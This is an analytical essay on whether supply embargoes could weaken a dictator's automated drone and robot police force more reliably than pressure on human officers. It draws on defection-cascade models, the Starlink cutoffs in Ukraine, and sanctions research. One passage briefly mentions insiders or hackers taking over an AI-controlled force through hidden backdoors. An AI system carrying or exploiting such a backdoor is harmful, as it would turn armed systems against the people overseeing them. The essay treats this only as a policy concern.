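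A ruler who did not need his citizens might still feed them out of conviction, to please a patron or to prevent an epidemic. He could also gain from letting foreigners see them starve, if that persuaded the sender to lift the embargo. If he let them starve, the sender might have to feed them through aid agencies, which would need his permission to enter the country.

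## Would denying supplies bite harder than pressing people?

An embargo on supplies would probably weaken a machine police force more reliably than hardship weakens a human one if it began before the ruler had built the force, or if it cut off something all the machines depend on. If the force already exists and has spare parts in storage, the embargo would usually work slowly and give the ruler years to adapt. Nobody has tried such an embargo, so these conclusions are inferred from past embargoes and how the equipment works.

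### Officers and machines under pressure

The table compares human officers in a country under sanctions with machines that can no longer get supplies.

| What happens | Officers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Pay or supplies stop | They may keep working unpaid for months | They stop once stocks run out |
| The ruler blames foreigners | Some may rally to him, at least at first | No effect |
| Citizens go hungry | Officers may sympathise, or have hungry relatives | No effect |
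| One leaves or breaks down | Others may follow | The rest keep working, unless they share a part or a service |
| The ruler needs a replacement | He can usually recruit one at home | He must usually import one |

The machines' column is inference. Past sanctions provide some evidence for the officers' column, though the evidence on rallying is more about ordinary citizens than police.

The argument for denying supplies predates concerns about AI. The Adam Smith Institute's *What Makes Sanctions Effective?* argues that sanctions can constrain a target that no amount of pressure would persuade, because a good it cannot buy at all has, in effect, an infinite price. A ruler who expects prison or death if he loses office is such a target. But embargoes seldom make a good impossible to buy. Russia, for example, paid about 72% more for controlled Chinese goods and kept making missiles.

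Some evidence suggests that denial succeeds more often than punishment. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that the UN's targeted sanctions, which apply to particular people, groups or goods, worked 27% of the time when they were meant to constrain a target or send a signal, and 10% of the time when they were meant to coerce it. However, constraining a target is easier than coercing it. A sender can do it by making the target's activities more expensive, and a constrained ruler may stay in office for decades. Some of the targets were rebel or terrorist groups, which have no state budget to draw on.

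Writers on AI disagree about whether machines would make a dictator safer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that he could build a totally loyal police force of drones and robots. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because machines have no sense of loyalty, honour or sacrifice. That lack would hardly matter while the machines obeyed him, but it might matter in a shortage. He can ask officers to work unpaid for their country, but no such appeal would keep a robot running when its battery fails.

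### How one defection becomes ten

When machines replace officers, a sender also loses the chance that the officers' loyalty will collapse all at once. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains how such a collapse can happen. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Each would speak out if enough others did so first, and the number needed is that person's threshold. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had already used thresholds to explain riots, with a crowd of 100 as his example.

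The same thing happens with ten officers. One has a threshold of 0 and will defect alone, the next needs to see one defection, the next needs two, and so on up to nine. The first officer's defection leads the second to defect, those two lead the third to defect, and eventually all ten have defected. If the second officer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first still defects, but the others don't, because each of them needs to see at least two defections.

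| Officers' thresholds | Average | How many defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | All ten |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | One |
| 1 for every officer | 1.0 | None |

The ruler could therefore survive by paying a bonus to one well-chosen officer, or fall because he missed one payment. The officers in the last row are, on average, the most willing to defect, but none of them defects because nobody will go first.

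Real groups are probably less sensitive to small gaps between thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated crowds in which people sometimes act a little before or after their threshold is reached. Small gaps then stopped far fewer cascades, and some cascades began without anyone whose threshold was 0. In the second row of the table, two officers are waiting for a second defection. If each has a 10% chance of acting early in any week, the chance that at least one acts early is 19% in a week and 88% over ten weeks. But a competent secret police would arrest the first defector long before the ten weeks were over.

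Kuran's model also helps to explain why hardship alone so seldom brings down a ruler. In it, a person sides openly with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

- S is the share of people he expects to side with the opposition, giving more weight to influential people.
- F and f are what he gains by siding with the opposition or with the government. Both gains grow with that side's support.
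- x is his private opinion, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely against it).
- N is the value he puts on being honest about that opinion.

An officer may completely oppose the ruler while all his colleagues appear loyal. If loyalty is worth 10 to him in pay and safety, and open opposition is worth 2 plus another 3 for being honest, he stays, because 10 is more than 5. More hunger in the villages cannot change this, since he already opposes the ruler completely. If sanctions cut his pay and privileges until loyalty is worth only 4, he defects, and his colleagues see him do it.

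Kuran concludes that growing discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself, whereas a fall in the government's ability to reward its supporters can do both. He quotes a Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." One can infer from his model that sanctions that leave a ruler unable to pay supporters are more dangerous to the ruler than sanctions that only make citizens poorer. Escribà-Folch and Wright's finding about personalist dictators is consistent with this.

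The evidence for the model is mostly that revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately told his associates the Shah would survive. Kuran later applied the model to Eastern Europe in 1989, in *Now out of Never*. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tested it in computer simulations, where cascades were rare but sweeping, and depended on how much people knew about one another. Nobody can measure officers' thresholds in advance, so the model explains a collapse much better than it predicts one. The ruler can't measure them either, which is partly why defection is so dangerous to him.

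### Why machines usually fail one at a time

A drone fleet that loses a tenth of its units each year shrinks, but it never reaches a point where one more failure brings down the rest, because one drone breaking does not make others more likely to break.

The ruler can also count his working units and spares and estimate when he will run short. He can't count his officers' opinions in the same way. With years of warning, he can find a smuggler, train mechanics or recruit human police again.

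A ruler can also protect the units he values most from shortages. Davis shows with a formal model that targeted sanctions lose much of their force when a government can easily move money from other groups to the people sanctioned. The same reasoning should apply to equipment. A ruler can take batteries from drones in quiet provinces and use them in the capital, without the resentment he would cause by neglecting a governor.

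The gradual decline of a drone fleet could still end in a sudden revolt, because the people it controls have thresholds too. Granovetter points out that joining a riot becomes safer as the riot grows, since the police are less likely to catch any one person. If citizens noticed fewer drones flying, a few might risk a protest, which would make it safer for others to join. A ruler could then lose a city in an afternoon after years of slow depletion. This is conjecture, and the embargo would have to damage the system enough for it to miss the early protesters. A working system might, as *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, stop a protest before it grew.

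### When machines fail together

Machines can fail together if they share a server, a licence or a supplier. If ten drones each have an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all ten fail that year is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one server that has a 10% chance of failing, the ruler will lose all of them together about one year in ten, even though the average loss in both cases is one drone a year.

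The war in Ukraine provides direct evidence of this. Ukrainian pilots steer many of their longer-range attack drones through Starshield, the military version of the American company SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that these drones began to lose their connection at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour on 14 October 2026, and at 60–80 the next day. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports that American and Western officials said the order to limit Starshield came from inside the White House.

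Kuragina (2026) reports in *Tethered to Starlink* that recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day of the restrictions were 71% below the previous month's average. The figure comes from one open-source project and covers one day, so part of the fall may be chance. But drone crews also described serious trouble, and one commander said his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night. The United States lifted the restrictions on 24 October and had reimposed them by 12 November. By comparison, Iran's air force lost a similar share of its working fighter aircraft over almost four years of war, purges and embargo.

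Russian troops had lost Starlink eight months earlier. They had been using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Polish research institute OSW (2026) reports that SpaceX cut off every terminal not registered in Ukraine on 5 February, and that Russian units mainly used older equipment for several days. By 9 February, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser, Russia was sending large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front.

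It is harder to tell how much this hurt Russia. The Insider, an independent Russian news site, reports Ukrainian figures of 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. But the drop began three days before the cut-off date OSW gives, so the cut-off cannot explain all of it. The Insider concludes that the loss slowed Russian decisions and coordination without ending communications, which seems about right. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) also found growing evidence that the loss had blunted Russia's advance, but it was unclear for how long.

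Both episodes involved armies, so applying them to a police force is an inference. A shared supplier could stop a ruler's drones within hours, and his recovery would depend on how quickly he found another supplier. Russia started replacing Starlink within days, though with a slower service. Kuragina expects that Ukraine would need years to build an independent satellite network, and thinks a mix of communication channels and autonomous drones is more realistic. A drone that steers itself needs no satellite link to a pilot, so a ruler with more advanced drones might be less vulnerable to such a cutoff than Ukraine is.

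An AI-controlled force could even change sides all at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that insiders or hackers might take over such a force, for instance through hidden backdoors. This would be worse for the ruler than a mutiny, because no unit would hesitate. An embargo might make a takeover easier by cutting off security updates, but that is conjecture, and the takeover would still depend mainly on sabotage.

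### When denial would win

A sender has the best chance against a ruler with few spare units, equipment that wears out fast and no patron, if all his suppliers refuse him at once. Without new supplies, a ruler who needs 4,000 units, owns 5,000 and loses them at a rate of 50% a year would run short in just over five months. One who also needs 4,000 but owns 20,000 and loses them at a rate of 9% a year could last almost 18 years.

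Some of these conditions conflict. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that sanctions hurt most when the target does not expect them, because it has had no time to stockpile, and that they work better when many countries take part. But Washington, Beijing and half a dozen other governments could not agree on an embargo overnight, and news of the talks would probably leak. A single government can act by surprise, as Washington did with Starshield, but usually only when it alone controls the supply.

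Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40% of the successes in changing a target's behaviour came in the first year, while about 60% of the failures lasted more than three years. Part of this pattern arises because sanctions that work can end early. An embargo on accelerators would do little in its first years, so a government that judged it by this timetable would give up too soon.

Few rulers would meet all the conditions. Rulers of small, isolated states come closest, but even North Korea and Cuba have managed to buy fuel.

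### Stopping construction or toppling a system

A leaky embargo can keep a ruler from building an automated police force even when it could never bring down a finished one, because the number of units smuggled in each year determines the size of the fleet they can sustain. If 9% of the units fail each year, the fleet eventually settles at yearly arrivals divided by 0.09, so 500 arrivals a year would support about 5,600 units.

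The table compares a ruler who starts with nothing and one who already owns 10,000 units. Both need 4,000.

| Units arriving each year | Starting with none, he reaches 4,000 after | Starting with 10,000, he falls below 4,000 after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (no embargo) | About 2 years | Never |
| 500 | About 14 years | Never |
| 300 | Never | About 26 years |
| None | Never | About 10 years |

An embargo that stops three-quarters of deliveries therefore delays the first ruler by about 12 years and does not endanger the second. The difference is much smaller for equipment that wears out quickly. With a 50% loss rate and 500 arrivals a year, the ruler with 10,000 units would fall below 4,000 in a little over two years.

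The numbers are invented, but the advantage of starting early holds for any durable equipment. Starting early is difficult in practice because the sender would have to act before the ruler had done anything with his machines, when a police data centre looks much like a university's. Delaying the ruler may also achieve little if he can use the time to find suppliers outside the embargo or learn to make do with fewer chips.

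During the delay, the ruler still needs people who can refuse his orders, which is probably the strongest argument for acting early. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their military systems. It argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could allow for disobedience as human control did.

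Extending this argument from armies to police is an inference. An embargo on accelerators would be a crude way to keep human officers in their jobs, and it would preserve only the possibility that they refuse orders. Iran's police could have refused in January 2026, but they shot the protesters.

### A partly automated force

Future rulers are much more likely to have partly automated police forces than forces with hardly any people in them. This is a conjecture, but it fits the evidence from China, where face-recognition software seems to have replaced only some patrol officers. A partly automated force needs spare parts for its machines and wages for its officers, so denying supplies and pressing people both apply to it.

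A ruler needs foreign currency both to reward his officers and to buy parts. He might earn $100 million a year abroad and spend $60 million on his officers and $40 million on parts. If sanctions cut his income to $70 million, he would be $30 million short. If an embargo raised the price of parts by 72%, as it did for Russia, he would be $29 million short. Both together would leave him $59 million short. He could then buy all the parts he needs and have about $1 million left for his officers, or pay his officers in full and buy only 15% of the parts.

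The ruler would first try to take the missing money from everyone else, as Saddam Hussein and the Rhodesian government did. He would have to choose between men and machines only when there was little left to take, and by then civilians would have suffered badly.

Automation also changes which people matter. If a few engineers keep the servers running, one who leaves with the passwords could do more damage than a hundred patrolmen who quit. The ruler can afford to pay a few people extremely well, even under sanctions, so an asset freeze or a fall in oil revenue might not persuade them to leave. An offer of a visa and a safe job abroad might be more effective. That is conjecture too, and the ruler would no doubt have the engineers watched.

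Automated surveillance could stop a cascade of defections. In the example of the ten officers, nobody follows the first defector if software identifies him and the police remove him before his colleagues hear of it. An embargo that weakened this surveillance could make a cascade more likely by letting officers learn what their colleagues really thought. Denial would then help punishment work, but no case yet shows this.

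Punishing insiders without restricting sales of machines could backfire. In *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites*, Wong, Grauvogel and Marinov model a ruler who decides how much power to delegate to an elite that may fight for him, walk away or stage a coup. The effect of sanctions on the elite depends on how much he trusts it. It seems fair to infer that a ruler who distrusted sanctioned officers would want to replace them with machines, which would be easier if the sanctioning governments still let their companies sell him the equipment.

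The two pressures would also tend to peak at different times. Langer's *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État*, which studied sanctions from 1972 to 2013, found that they initially raised the likelihood of a coup by more than four percentage points, with an especially strong effect in personalist regimes, but that the effect then faded. Some of the increase may reflect crises that produced both the sanctions and the coups, the problem Licht found in earlier research on leaders. But if Langer is right about the timing, officers would be most likely to move against the ruler in the first year or two, while he still had plenty of spare parts. By the time his machines began to fail, the remaining officers would mostly be those who had adapted to the sanctions or profited from them. For both pressures to peak together, the sender would have to restrict the machines years before it put pressure on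 the officers.
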